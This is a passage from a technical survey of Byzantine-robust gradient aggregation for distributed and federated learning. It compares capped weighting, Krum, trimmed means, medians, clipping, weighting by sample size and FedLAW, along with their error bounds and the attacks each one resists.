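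Pruning can also remove some honest workers, which weakens the guarantee. In the analysis by Hopkins and colleagues, the cap on each worker's weight rises from 1/((1 − ε)n) to 1/((1 − 3ε)n). With 100 workers, ten of them corrupted, the cap rises from 1/90 to 1/70, and the corrupted workers' total weight can reach 0.14 instead of 0.11.

Filtering's guarantee doesn't require pruning, but a server should still reject gradients with extreme values before it computes any scores. In single-precision arithmetic, the square of any number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity.

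### Holding the centre fixed

The server can also alternate between updating the weights and updating the centre. It holds the centre fixed and chooses the weights that minimise the spread around it, which is a convex problem. It then moves the centre to the new weighted mean and repeats.

*Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (Zhang and Singer, 2026) applies capped weighted averaging to moment-based estimation, which fits a statistical model by matching its predicted averages, such as the mean and the mean square, to those of the data. A few bad observations can distort the data's averages. Zhang and Singer compute a gradient for each observation and combine the gradients with capped weights, so each observation is treated as a worker. They weight the gradients instead of the raw data because the gradients determine how bad observations affect the fit, and because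 a gradient has one coordinate per model parameter, usually far fewer than the data have.

Their algorithm starts from the geometric median. It then treats the choice of weights as a game in which one player lowers the weights of distant gradients and the other picks a mixture of directions with large spread. Using a mixture lets the algorithm penalise outliers in several directions at once. After T rounds, the spread around the fixed centre exceeds its minimum by at most

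4ν(√(log(1/(1 − ε))/T) + √(log d/T)),

where ν is the squared distance between the two gradients furthest apart.

After each move, the centre's distance from the true mean gradient is at most √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) times its previous distance, plus a fixed error. This factor is 0.35 when a tenth of the observations are bad and 0.87 when three tenths are, so reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes about five moves in the first case and 32 in the second. The factor reaches 1 at ε = 1/3, which is also the threshold for stationary points.

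Zhang and Singer save time by reusing the same weights for several steps of the fit. This is reasonable for bad observations, which cannot change during the fit, but it would be dangerous with Byzantine workers. A corrupted worker could send an ordinary gradient in the round when the server chooses the weights and an extreme one in the next round, when the server reuses those weights.

### Finding the direction without a d-by-d matrix

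For a model with a million parameters, the weighted covariance has 10¹² entries and would take four terabytes to store at four bytes per entry. The gradients of 30 workers take only 120 megabytes. The server can find v from the gradients alone with the power method, which starts from a random vector x and repeatedly replaces it with C_w x, rescaled to length one. The product is

C_w x = w₁(x·(g₁ − g_w))(g₁ − g_w) + … + wₙ(x·(gₙ − g_w))(gₙ − g_w),

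so the server takes one inner product per worker and then forms a weighted sum of the centred gradients. This costs on the order of nd operations, like a plain average. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt need a direction with at least 0.9 of the largest variance, which takes on the order of log d repetitions.

The total amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of rounds. The table omits logarithmic factors. The first two rows and the last come from Hopkins and colleagues. Filtering takes at most 2f rounds because each round removes at least one worker and honest workers lose no more weight in total than corrupted ones.

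| Method | Rounds, at most on the order of | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Projected subgradient descent | nd²/ε² | n²d³/ε² |
| Multiplicative weights after pruning | d | nd² |
| Filtering | εn | εn²d |
| Matrix multiplicative weights | 1 | nd |

Matrix multiplicative weights, a method by Dong, Hopkins and Li, also scores gradients along a mixture of directions. It uses random approximations to avoid large matrices, and its total running time is within logarithmic factors of the time needed to compute a plain average. For distributed training, where n is usually much smaller than d, filtering has a much better bound than the subgradient method. These bounds are for the worst case, and in the simulations even the slower methods can finish in far fewer rounds.

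When n is small, the server can also avoid rereading the gradients in every round. It computes the inner products gᵢ·gⱼ between all pairs of workers once, which takes on the order of n²d operations. From these numbers and the current weights it can form the n-by-n matrix B with entries

Bᵢⱼ = √(wᵢwⱼ) · (gᵢ − g_w)·(gⱼ − g_w).

B and C_w have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If u is the unit eigenvector of B for its largest eigenvalue λ, the score of any worker with positive weight is

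sᵢ = λuᵢ²/wᵢ.

The whole loop can run on the n² inner products between gradients (900 for 30 workers), and the server returns to the gradients only to compute the final average. Running the power method directly on the gradients reads them about twice per repetition, so using the inner products takes less computation after roughly n/4 total repetitions.

Inner products are sums over coordinates, so several machines can each hold a slice of every gradient, compute the n-by-n matrix of inner products for that slice, and add their matrices together. The resulting weights are the same as those a single server would compute, unlike in schemes that choose separate weights for each block of coordinates.

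### Why the server has to see individual gradients

A plain average requires only the sum of the gradients. Many training systems therefore use all-reduce, in which machines pass partial sums to one another until all of them have the total. In the common ring version, each machine sends about 2d numbers regardless of how many machines take part, and no machine needs to collect all the individual gradients. Capped weighting needs more than the sum, because the right weights depend on how the gradients are spread, and sets of gradients with different spreads can have the same sum.

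Sending every gradient to one server creates a bottleneck. With 1,000 workers and a billion parameters at two bytes each, the server would receive two terabytes per round. The work can instead be split among n machines, each of which collects a slice of d/n of the d coordinates from every worker, computes its share of the inner products and later averages its slice. Each machine then sends only about 2d numbers, plus the small matrices of inner products. But the machines that handle the slices must be trustworthy. If the workers handle them, a corrupted worker can falsify its slice of the result no matter how well the weights were chosen. All-reduce has a similar weakness, since a corrupted machine can alter the partial sums it passes on.

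A single gradient can reveal details of the data used to compute it, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, in which workers hide their gradients with random masks that cancel when the server adds everything up. The server can recover only the sum, which protects the privacy of honest workers but also makes it harder to detect corrupted ones.

Cryptographic methods can compute the inner products without revealing the gradients, but they add overhead. Each worker could then multiply its gradient by its assigned weight and submit the result through secure aggregation. The protocol must verify that each worker submits the same gradient that the server scored. Otherwise, a corrupted worker could receive a normal weight for one vector and submit another.

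A simpler compromise is to sum gradients securely within small groups and apply capped weighting to the group averages. This hides individual gradients but increases the corrupted fraction, since one corrupted worker can corrupt its group's average. If ten of 100 workers are corrupted, groups of two can leave ten of the 50 averages corrupted, or 20%. Groups of five can leave ten of the 20 averages corrupted, or half, which is too many for any aggregation rule.

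## Subset averaging, trimming, medians and clipping compared with capped weights

Most well-known aggregation rules also weight the workers, even if their designers describe the rules differently. Comparing those weights with the cap of 1/(n − f) helps explain why some rules have much larger errors than others.

### Averaging the tightest subset

Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) compares every set of n − f workers and returns the average gradient of the set whose gradient covariance has the smallest spectral norm. Weighting the workers in one such set equally gives a corner of the capped simplex, so SMEA minimises the same quantity as capped weighting, but only over these corners.

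Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) introduced SMEA in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* and proved that its robustness coefficient κ is at most 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², with the honest variance measured by the spectral norm. The earlier proof for capped weighting gives SMEA a smaller coefficient, κ = 4f/(n − 2f). That proof applies to any capped weighting whose spread is no larger than that of the honest workers, and SMEA's choice meets this condition because the honest workers are one of the sets it compares. With ten workers and f = 2, the coefficient falls from 1.78 to 1.33.

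The drawback is that the search has to compare about 17 trillion sets when there are 100 workers and f = 10, and each set needs its own eigenvalue computation. Capped weighting is the continuous relaxation of this problem, so it also allows mixtures of the sets.

Mixtures can also be more accurate. Suppose three workers, one of them corrupted, send the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from its centre. The covariance of any two corners has spectral norm 0.75, so all three pairs tie and SMEA returns the midpoint of one side. The honest mean is the midpoint of the side between the two honest workers' corners, so SMEA's error is 0.87 if it picks a different side. Equal weights on all three workers reduce the spectral norm to 0.5 and give the centre of the triangle, which is 0.5 from the honest mean whichever worker is corrupted.

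Minimum-diameter averaging, an older rule, averages the set of n − f gradients with the smallest diameter, where a set's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its gradients. Its error is at most 2f/(n − f) times the diameter of the honest set. At most f of the kept gradients are corrupted, and replacing them with the dropped honest gradients turns the kept set into the honest set. The two sets share at least one worker, and every gradient in either set lies within one honest diameter of that worker's gradient. Each replacement therefore moves the average by at most two honest diameters divided by n − f.

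No rule can have a factor below f/(n − f) in this kind of bound, but the diameter can be large. With standard Gaussian noise in a million coordinates, two honest gradients are about 1,414 apart, so the bound is about 314 when a tenth of the workers are corrupted.

*Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) avoids the long search by considering only n sets, each containing one worker and its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours. Its MeanwO rule averages the set with the smallest sum of squared distances to the worker at its centre. The rule takes on the order of n²d operations and achieves κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², but this κ applies when the honest variance is measured by the trace.

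### Trusting a single worker

Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule uses a similar score. For each worker, it adds up the squared distances from that worker's gradient to its nearest neighbours, then returns the gradient with the lowest total. That gradient therefore gets a weight of 1, far above the cap.

Allouah and colleagues analyse a version of Krum that counts the n − f nearest gradients, including the worker's own, and prove that κ is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). This bound is still 6 when no workers are corrupted, because Krum returns a single gradient, which is noisier than the average of many. MeanwO selects the same worker as this version of Krum, apart from ties, but then averages the gradients in that worker's neighbourhood. With one corrupted worker in ten, averaging lowers the bound on κ from 6.75 to 0.84.

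Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, so each selected worker has weight 1/m. These weights are within the cap only if m is at least n − f, and they are a corner of the capped simplex when m equals n − f.

### Separate weights in each coordinate

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate, so each remaining value has weight 1/(n − 2f). This weight is also above the cap. With ten workers and f = 2, it is 1/6 and the cap is 1/8. The coordinate-wise median is the extreme case of trimming and keeps only the middle value, or the middle two if n is even. Yin and colleagues analysed both rules for distributed training.

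A coordinate-wise trimmed mean or median can use different workers' values in different coordinates, so the result may not be a weighted average of the workers' gradients. For example, if three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is not a weighted average of those vectors because the coordinates of any such average sum to 1.

The trimmed mean can safely exceed the cap because the values it keeps lie in the middle. If q corrupted values survive in some coordinate, at most f − q of the f values dropped at each end are corrupted, so at least q of them are honest. Each surviving corrupted value can therefore be paired with a dropped honest value at least as far from the honest mean. Allouah and colleagues use this pairing to prove that κ is at most 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², the same as for MeanwO. When ε is small, this is within a constant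 factor of the best possible.

Their bound for the median, 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)², never falls below 4. Even when every worker is honest, the median can miss the mean, no matter how many workers there are. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows this with a skewed distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26.

They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. With no corrupted workers, Krum and the median-based rules reached at most about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common classes. Gradients from the rarer digits looked like outliers, so the model never learned those digits. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

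### How small errors add up over many coordinates

Suppose a tenth of the workers are corrupted, and honest gradients have mean zero and standard Gaussian noise in each of a million coordinates. The corrupted workers all send 0.2 in every coordinate. This looks unremarkable, since about 42% of honest values are larger. But it moves the median of each coordinate to about 0.14, and errors in different coordinates combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

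√(0.14² + 0.14² + … + 0.14²) = 0.14 · √d = 140.

The plain average moves by 0.02 per coordinate, or 20 for the whole vector. The trimmed mean resists this attack better than the median, but it is vulnerable to another. If the corrupted workers send 10 in every coordinate, trimming removes all their values, but it also removes the lowest 11% of honest values. This shifts each coordinate by about 0.21 and the whole vector by about 213.

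The spectral norm reveals both attacks because it combines the coordinates. Along the diagonal direction, where all coordinates increase equally, the vector of 0.2s is 200 from the honest mean, while honest gradients are typically about 1 from it. The corrupted workers raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 3,600. With enough workers, minimising the spectral norm over the capped simplex limits the error to about 0.71.

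The coefficients for Krum, MeanwO, the trimmed mean and the medians do not contain d, but they multiply the trace, which can increase the error by a factor of up to √d. This factor is also at most √(n − f − 1), where n − f is the number of honest workers, so with 20 honest workers it is at most √19, or about 4.4, even for a model with a million parameters. It can reach √d only when there are more honest workers than coordinates, which is rare in training.

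SMEA's designers needed the stricter measure for private training, in which each worker hides its data by adding random noise to every coordinate of its gradient. The trace of the noise's covariance grows in proportion to d, while their bound on its spectral norm grows as 1 + d/(n − f).

### Weights that fall with distance

At the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the received gradients, the unit vectors pointing towards the workers cancel out. If y is that point and no gradient coincides with it, this means that

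y = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ, with wᵢ proportional to 1/‖gᵢ − y‖.

A gradient ten times closer to y therefore has ten times the weight. The weights have no fixed cap, so a worker whose gradient is very close to y can have almost all of the total weight. A corrupted gradient far from y has little weight, but it pulls on y as strongly as a nearby one, because the pull is weight times distance.

In many dimensions, honest workers resist this pull only weakly. With the same Gaussian noise in a million coordinates, their gradients all lie about 1,000 from the mean, in nearly perpendicular directions. If corrupted workers pull y a distance s away from the mean, the honest unit vectors point back along that line by only about s/√(d + s²) on average. The two groups balance when

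(1 − ε) · s/√(d + s²) = ε,

which gives s ≈ 112 for ε = 0.1. Allouah and colleagues prove the same bound on κ for the geometric median as for the coordinate-wise median.

### Limiting displacement instead of weight

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, starts from a centre v, usually the previous round's aggregate. The server shortens any gradient's displacement from v to at most a radius τ, then averages the displacements:

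v_new = v + (1/n) · (sum of (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖) over all workers i).

The server can repeat this step from the new centre. Every worker has the same weight, 1/n, and can move the result by at most τ/n in one step. Together, the corrupted workers can move it by at most ετ, however large their gradients are. Clipping limits this distance directly, given a good centre and a suitable radius, whereas capped weighting limits each worker's weight and relies on the spread of the gradients to limit the distance.

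Each clipped displacement depends only on one worker's gradient and v, so the server needs only the sum of these displacements. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore describe clipping as compatible with secure aggregation. The protocol would still have to check that no worker submits a displacement longer than τ.

In the earlier example with five workers, the honest gradients are (3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with mean (1, 0), and the corrupted worker sends (−9, 0). Suppose τ = 3 and the server starts from the honest mean. The honest displacements cancel, and the corrupted worker moves the centre by 3/5 to (0.4, 0). After more steps, the centre settles at (0.25, 0), where the honest displacements sum to (4 × 0.75, 0) = (3, 0) and cancel the corrupted worker's clipped displacement of (−3, 0). The result is the same if the corrupted worker sends (−9,000,000, 0). Minimising the spectral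 norm over the capped simplex drops the corrupted worker and returns the honest mean exactly.

The original guarantee covers at most 10% corrupted workers and has a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, from July 2026, proves a much better one:

κ = 4ε/(√(1 − ε) − √ε)² for every ε below one half.

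This is 1 for ε = 0.1 and 4 for ε = 0.2, compared with 0.5 and 1.33 for the capped minimum. The radius in the proof depends on the variance of the honest gradients and on the distance from v to their mean, neither of which is available to the server. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes updating the radius as the centre moves. The choice of radius may matter less in practice, since Karimireddy and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stable for radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000.

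### Ignoring gradients beyond a radius

The July 2026 paper also shows that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a gradient's distance up to τ and linearly beyond that. Outliers therefore still influence the result however distant they are, which causes a bias like the one in the five-worker example.

When all the corrupted workers pull in the same direction and ε is small enough, the paper's formula gives clipping a squared bias of f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, which equals the lower bound on κ. Clipping is therefore not unusually bad in hard cases, but it makes the same error even when the corrupted gradients are so far from the honest ones that a server could safely discard them.

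The paper's alternative, the truncated-quadratic loss, is constant beyond the radius τ, so gradients outside it do not affect the centre. The server repeatedly moves the centre towards the gradients within τ, and it converges to their plain average. If k workers remain, each has weight 1/k, which is within the cap as long as k is at least n − f.

With a radius of τ = 3 in the five-worker example, this rule starts from the plain average, (−1, 0), and converges to the honest mean. With τ = 2, the only gradient within the radius is the one at (−1, 0) itself, so the centre never moves. The server has to estimate a suitable radius, and the paper uses medians of each coordinate to do so.

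The truncated-quadratic rule has the same bound on κ as clipping, so any advantage has to come from easier cases. The paper's experiments are consistent with this. In them, a digit classifier was trained with 20 workers, seven of them corrupted, under six attacks. The truncated-quadratic rule's lowest accuracy was 91.5%, compared with about 65% for Krum, the next best, and 9.8% for the Huber rule. But the Huber rule was more accurate under two attacks that used corrupted gradients smaller than the honest ones (94.3% against 91.5%, and 96.0% against 94.1%). The experiments did not include a rule based on the spectral norm.

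### Improving a rule by averaging neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues' *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each received gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, including itself. The server then applies another rule, such as Krum, to the n mixed vectors. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

Each mixed vector averages the gradients of n − f workers, so its weights are a corner of the capped simplex. Krum still picks a single vector after mixing, but no worker's weight in that vector exceeds 1/(n − f). The geometric median of the mixed vectors also respects the cap, because it is a weighted average of vectors that do.

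Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, instead apply the original rule first and then average. Their centred trimmed meta-aggregator uses that rule's output as a fixed centre and averages the n − f gradients closest to it. This is the easy case of capped weighting, in which the scores stay fixed. The coefficient is at most 16ε(κ + 1). Besides running the original rule, the method needs on the order of nd + n log n operations, while mixing needs n²d.

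Both guarantees help most when few workers are corrupted. With 1% corrupted, Krum's bound on κ falls from 6.1 to 0.57 with mixing and to 1.1 with the meta-aggregator. With 10% corrupted, neither method improves the bound. Mixing improves it only when the corrupted fraction is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth.

But these comparisons are between upper bounds, and mixing can help well beyond that point. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 workers, four of which were corrupted, and the data differed greatly between workers. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across five attacks.

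| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 79.0 |

Both methods choose neighbours by their full distance across all coordinates, so they do not remove the extra factor that many coordinates can add.

### The rules side by side

The coefficient κ is convenient for comparing these rules because it is enough to analyse training with any of them, as Ruan and colleagues do, but it describes only the worst case. Yi and colleagues give an example with 11 workers in which the same received vectors could come from seven spread-out honest workers with four corrupted ones among them, or from seven tightly grouped honest workers with four corrupted ones outside the group. Any rule that does better than the plain average in one case does worse than the plain average in the other.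 Yi and colleagues suggest that the server compute an update for each case and let the workers vote for the model with the lower loss on fresh data.

In the table, the numbers in brackets give κ at ε = 0.1, for which the lower bound on κ is 0.125. The fourth column gives the largest extra factor in the error when the honest spread is measured in the spectral norm, where r is the smaller of d and n − f − 1. The breakdown points assume that the operator correctly sets f or the radius for rules that need it. Computational complexities omit constants and, for filtering, logarithmic factors.

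| Rule | Implied weights | Bound on κ | Extra factor | Breakdown point | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1/n each | none | – | 1/n | nd |
| Capped weighting, exact minimum | at most 1/(n − f) | 4f/(n − 2f) (0.50) | none | 1/2 | non-convex search |
| Filtering | at most 1/(n − 2f) | order f/n for small ε (0.90) | none | 1/2 | fnd |
| SMEA | 1/(n − f) for n − f workers | 4f/(n − 2f) (0.50) | none | 1/2 | n²d, plus n³ per subset |
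| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1/(n − f) for n − f workers | error at most 2f/(n − f) diameters | included in the diameter | 1/2 | n²d, plus n² per subset |
| MeanwO | 1/(n − f) for n − f workers | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² (0.84) | √r | 1/2 | n²d |
| Krum | 1 for one worker | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) (6.75) | √r | 1/2 | n²d |
| Trimmed mean | 1/(n − 2f) in each coordinate | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² (0.84) | √r | 1/2 | nd log n |
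| Coordinate-wise median | all on the middle value of each coordinate | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² (5.06) | √r | 1/2 | nd |
| Geometric median | proportional to 1/distance | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² (5.06) | √r | 1/2 | nd per step |
| Centred clipping | 1/n each, with limited displacement | 4ε/(√(1 − ε) − √ε)² (1.00) | √r | 1/2 | nd per step |
| Truncated-quadratic | equal within the radius, zero outside | 4ε/(√(1 − ε) − √ε)² (1.00) | √r | 1/2 | nd per step |
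| Mixing, then trimmed mean | at most 1/(n − f) in each coordinate | 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f) (1.64) | √r | 1/2 | n²d |
| Trimmed mean, then meta-aggregator | 1/(n − f) for n − f workers | 16ε(κ + 1) (2.95) | √r | 1/2 | nd log n |

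## Workers with unequal weights: data size, delay and learned weights

Most federated systems start from unequal weights. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server weights each worker's result by the number of samples the worker holds, so that every sample counts equally, which reduces noise. Suppose two honest workers draw samples from the same source, and one holds 10,000 while the other holds 100. If the server weights them equally, the average has about 25 times the variance it would have with weights proportional to sample size.

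Delay and rare labels are also reasons to weight honest workers differently. When workers run at different speeds, the slower ones compute their gradients on an outdated model. A worker whose data includes rare labels may deserve more weight than the size of its dataset suggests, because few other workers have examples of those labels.

### A separate cap for each worker

Let ωᵢ be the base weight of worker i, which is the weight it would receive if everyone were honest. The base weights sum to one. The target is now the average of the honest gradients weighted by ωᵢ, and the cap becomes

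0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ ωᵢ/(1 − ε),

where ε is an upper bound on the corrupted workers' share of the base weight, not on their share of the headcount. With ωᵢ = 1/n, this is the earlier cap of 1/(n − f).

The earlier guarantees also hold for unequal weights, because a worker with 300 samples can be treated as 300 workers that each hold one sample and send the same gradient, and the earlier bounds allow repeated vectors. Corrupted workers can therefore hold at most ε/(1 − ε) of the weight. If the server minimises ‖C_w‖ under these caps, the error is at most 2√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) times the standard deviation of the honest gradients, with each gradient counted by its base weight.

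Suppose five workers hold 400, 300, 100, 100 and 100 samples, and the server sets ε = 0.3. The guarantee then holds if the second worker is corrupted, or if all three small workers are, even though they are a majority of the five. It does not hold if the largest worker is corrupted. No choice of ε protects against a corrupted worker with half the base weight or more.

### What a false claim about data size can do

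Workers usually report their own sample sizes, and the server cannot check them without seeing private data. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes two versions of the resulting "weight attack": attackers with very little data can claim as much as everyone else, or attackers with an ordinary amount can claim far more. The survey *Federated Learning* (2021) points out that a false size changes how the server processes the updates, in addition to the harm done by the attacker's own update.

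Suppose nine honest workers hold 100 samples each, and a tenth, corrupted worker claims 8,100, which gives it 90% of the base weight. The operator knows that at most one worker in ten is corrupted, so sets ε = 0.1. The corrupted worker's cap is then 0.9/(1 − 0.1) = 1, so it may receive all the weight. The nine honest workers' caps sum to only 0.11, so every permitted weighting gives the corrupted worker at least 0.89. The operator is right about the number of corrupted workers, but this offers no protection here because ε has to bound their share of the base weight.

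Other robust rules fail in the same way when they use claimed sizes as weights. A weighted median, for example, returns the value of any worker that holds more than half the weight. *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) tested this on recognising handwritten digits and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. In the digit task, 100 workers shared 60,000 images very unevenly. A single attacker that claimed ten million samples would hold more than 99% of the base weight. Accuracy fell quickly under the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

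In the same experiments, ignoring the data sizes and weighting all workers equally reduced accuracy even when nobody attacked. The drop was especially large with the median, which can lie far from the mean when workers hold very different amounts of data.

### Truncating the claims

Portnoy and colleagues propose a compromise in which the server caps each claimed size mᵢ at a limit U. It chooses the largest U for which the f largest capped sizes make up no more than a chosen share of the total. Any f corrupted workers then hold at most that share, so the server can safely use it as ε.

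In the ten-worker example, a share of 0.2 gives U = 225, because 225/(900 + 225) = 0.2. The cap on the corrupted worker's weight falls from 1 to 0.25. The share cannot go below f/n, which is 0.1 here and gives every worker the same weight.

Truncation meets the chosen limit with the smallest total change to the sizes. A larger f requires a smaller U, and an operator who does not know f can plot U against f before choosing. When there are too many workers to examine every size, the operator can use a random sample to check, with high probability, that a given U meets the limit.

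In the experiments, the median and the trimmed mean withstood the attacks when data sizes were truncated so that a corrupted 10% of workers would hold at most half of the total weight. Without attackers, truncation gave about the same accuracy as the full sizes.

Weighted-Clique, an algorithm from *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), sets the limit without a chosen share. It cuts larger sizes down to the (2f + 1)-th largest (2αm + 1 in the paper's notation, where m is the number of workers and α the corrupted fraction). At least 2f + 1 workers then tie for the largest size, so f corrupted workers hold less than half the base weight. At least f + 1 of the 2f + 1 largest claims come from honest workers, so corrupted workers cannot push the limit above the largest honest worker's true size by exaggerating. In the ten-worker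 example, the limit is the third-largest claim, 100.

The algorithm estimates a single number, such as an expected reward, from the average that each worker reports. It draws an interval around each average, narrower for workers with more data after truncation, and finds the largest group of intervals that share a common point. The estimate is the mean of that group's averages, weighted by truncated size. If all n workers hold N samples with standard deviation σ, the error is of order

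(σ/√N) · (1/√n + ε√log n).

More data per worker also reduces the error from corruption, because the honest workers' averages move closer together and corrupted workers can't deviate as far without standing out.

### The cost to honest workers with a lot of data

The server applies the limit to true and false claims alike. If the tenth worker in the example were honest and really held 8,100 samples, truncation at 225 would cut its base weight from 90% to 20%. Training would then minimise a different average of the workers' losses. For any model, the two averages differ by at most 0.7 times the gap between the highest and lowest worker's loss, because truncation moves 0.7 of the total weight. The difference is small when the workers have similar data, but it can be large when the largest worker's data are unlike the rest.

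The worker can still compute its gradient on all 8,100 samples, which makes the gradient more accurate even though the worker's weight stays limited. Portnoy and colleagues consider having honest workers use only as many samples as the limit allows, which fits the existing theory better, but they note that accuracy is higher in practice when workers use all their samples.

The error bound for Weighted-Clique does not improve when the 2f workers with the most data get more, even an unlimited amount, and the 2022 paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this loss. Suppose f = 2 and four workers claim unlimited data. Two report an average of exactly 0 and the other two report exactly 1. Either pair could be corrupted, so the server has to decide between them using the smaller samples of the other workers. The paper's online learning algorithm therefore keeps all honest workers on the same policy,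 so that they collect similar amounts of data and little is wasted.

### Weighting workers by how many updates they send

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any worker replies. Slow workers contribute fewer updates than fast ones, and their gradients come from models that the server has since changed. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) sets each worker's base weight in proportion to sᵢ, the number of updates it has sent so far. Workers with long delays therefore get lower base weights, although the weight does not depend directly on the age of the latest gradient.

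The counts suit the way workers compute their gradients in this method. For each update, an honest worker draws a fresh sample and computes its gradient at both the current model and the model it received last time. It then sends

new estimate = current gradient + (1 − 1/sᵢ) · (previous estimate − gradient at the previous model).

The correction lets the worker reuse its whole history even though the model has since changed. The expected squared error of its estimate is at most V/sᵢ for some constant V. Weighting by sᵢ lowers the bound for the honest workers' combined estimate to V divided by the total number of honest updates.

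The corrupted share ε is now the share of all updates that come from corrupted workers, and the theory requires it to stay below one half throughout training. The server counts the updates itself, so workers cannot misreport these counts as they can their data sizes. But a corrupted worker can raise its count by skipping the computation and replying at once. This makes the bound on ε hard to guarantee unless the server limits how often each worker may reply.

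The server combines the estimates with a weighted version of the centred trimmed meta-aggregator. It starts from a weighted median or weighted geometric median and keeps the nearest workers until they hold exactly 1 − ε of the base weight, splitting the last worker's weight if necessary. Suppose four workers have base weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from nearest to furthest, and ε = 0.2. The server keeps the first two workers and half the weight of the third. After rescaling, their weights are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, with the first two at their caps of ωᵢ/(1 − ε).

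Dahan and Levy prove that if the median has robustness coefficient κ, the trimmed average has a coefficient of at most 60ε(1 + κ). This improves on the median's guarantee only if ε is below 1/60, although the experiments found gains at much higher values of ε. When the loss is convex and all workers draw data from the same source, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Delays add only a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Guarantees for earlier asynchronous methods with Byzantine workers left some error however many updates were made.

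Dahan and Levy also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, eight of them corrupted. The corrupted workers sent 30% of the updates in one test and 40% in another. Weighted rules were more accurate than unweighted ones in both. An unweighted rule counts every worker equally, and 47% of the workers were corrupted, which is close to the 50% limit for such a rule. The main drawback is that the server needs memory to store the latest estimate from every worker.

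### FedLAW: learning the weights during training

Parsa and colleagues released FedLAW in November 2025 and later presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. FedLAW learns the weights together with the model instead of taking base weights as given. The motivation is that some labels may be scarce among the workers that remain after the server removes corrupted ones, and equal weights cannot correct the imbalance.

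Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss of the model θ on worker i's data. FedLAW looks for the model and weights that minimise

w₁L₁(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ),

where no weight exceeds a cap t and at most s weights are non-zero. This objective does not directly ask for balanced labels. It gives more weight to workers on whose data the model already does well, and a worker with rare labels may have a high loss.

Each update of the model takes two rounds of communication:

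1. The server sends θ, and worker i returns its gradient gᵢ. Using the current weights, the server takes a trial step to θ̃ = θ − γg_w, where γ is the learning rate.
2. The server sends θ̃, and worker i returns its loss L̃ᵢ and its gradient g̃ᵢ at that point.

The server then computes a new number for each worker,

uᵢ = wᵢ + β(γ gᵢ·g̃_w − L̃ᵢ),

where β is a step size and g̃_w is the weighted average of the second set of gradients. It keeps the s largest of these numbers, sets the others to zero, and projects the result onto the capped simplex. Finally, it discards the trial step and takes a real one from θ, using the original gradients and the new weights.

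The formula for uᵢ is a gradient descent step on the weighted loss after the trial step. Raising a worker's weight makes its loss count more and changes where the trial step lands. A worker therefore gains weight relative to the others if its loss is low or if its gradient agrees with the group's gradient after the step. A corrupted worker with false labels tends to have a high loss and a gradient that disagrees with the group's. One that reverses its gradient can report a normal loss, but its gradient points the wrong way. In a test with ten workers, four of them corrupted, FedLAW removed the workers with reversed gradients sooner than a variant that used only the losses.

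Parsa and colleagues argue that faster learning can largely make up for the second round of communication.

### How unequal the learned weights can be

With t = 1/(n − f) and s = n − f, only uniform averages of n − f workers are possible, so unequal weights need a higher cap t. In the experiments, s was the true number of honest workers and t was 1/(s − 10). With 200 workers, 80 of them corrupted, s was 120 and t was 1/110.

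This looser cap still limits each worker to at most 9% more than an equal share, though a few workers can have much less. Most of FedLAW's advantage in the experiments therefore probably comes from which workers it excludes. The looser cap also raises the maximum combined weight of the corrupted workers from 67% (80/120) to 73% (80/110). The proof of robustness assumes the tighter cap, so it does not cover these settings.

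### Why FedLAW needs a limit on gradient length

For a small learning rate, the weighted loss after the trial step is approximately

w₁L₁(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ) − γ‖g_w‖².

When the losses are similar, minimising this means making the aggregate as long as possible. The length of the aggregate satisfies

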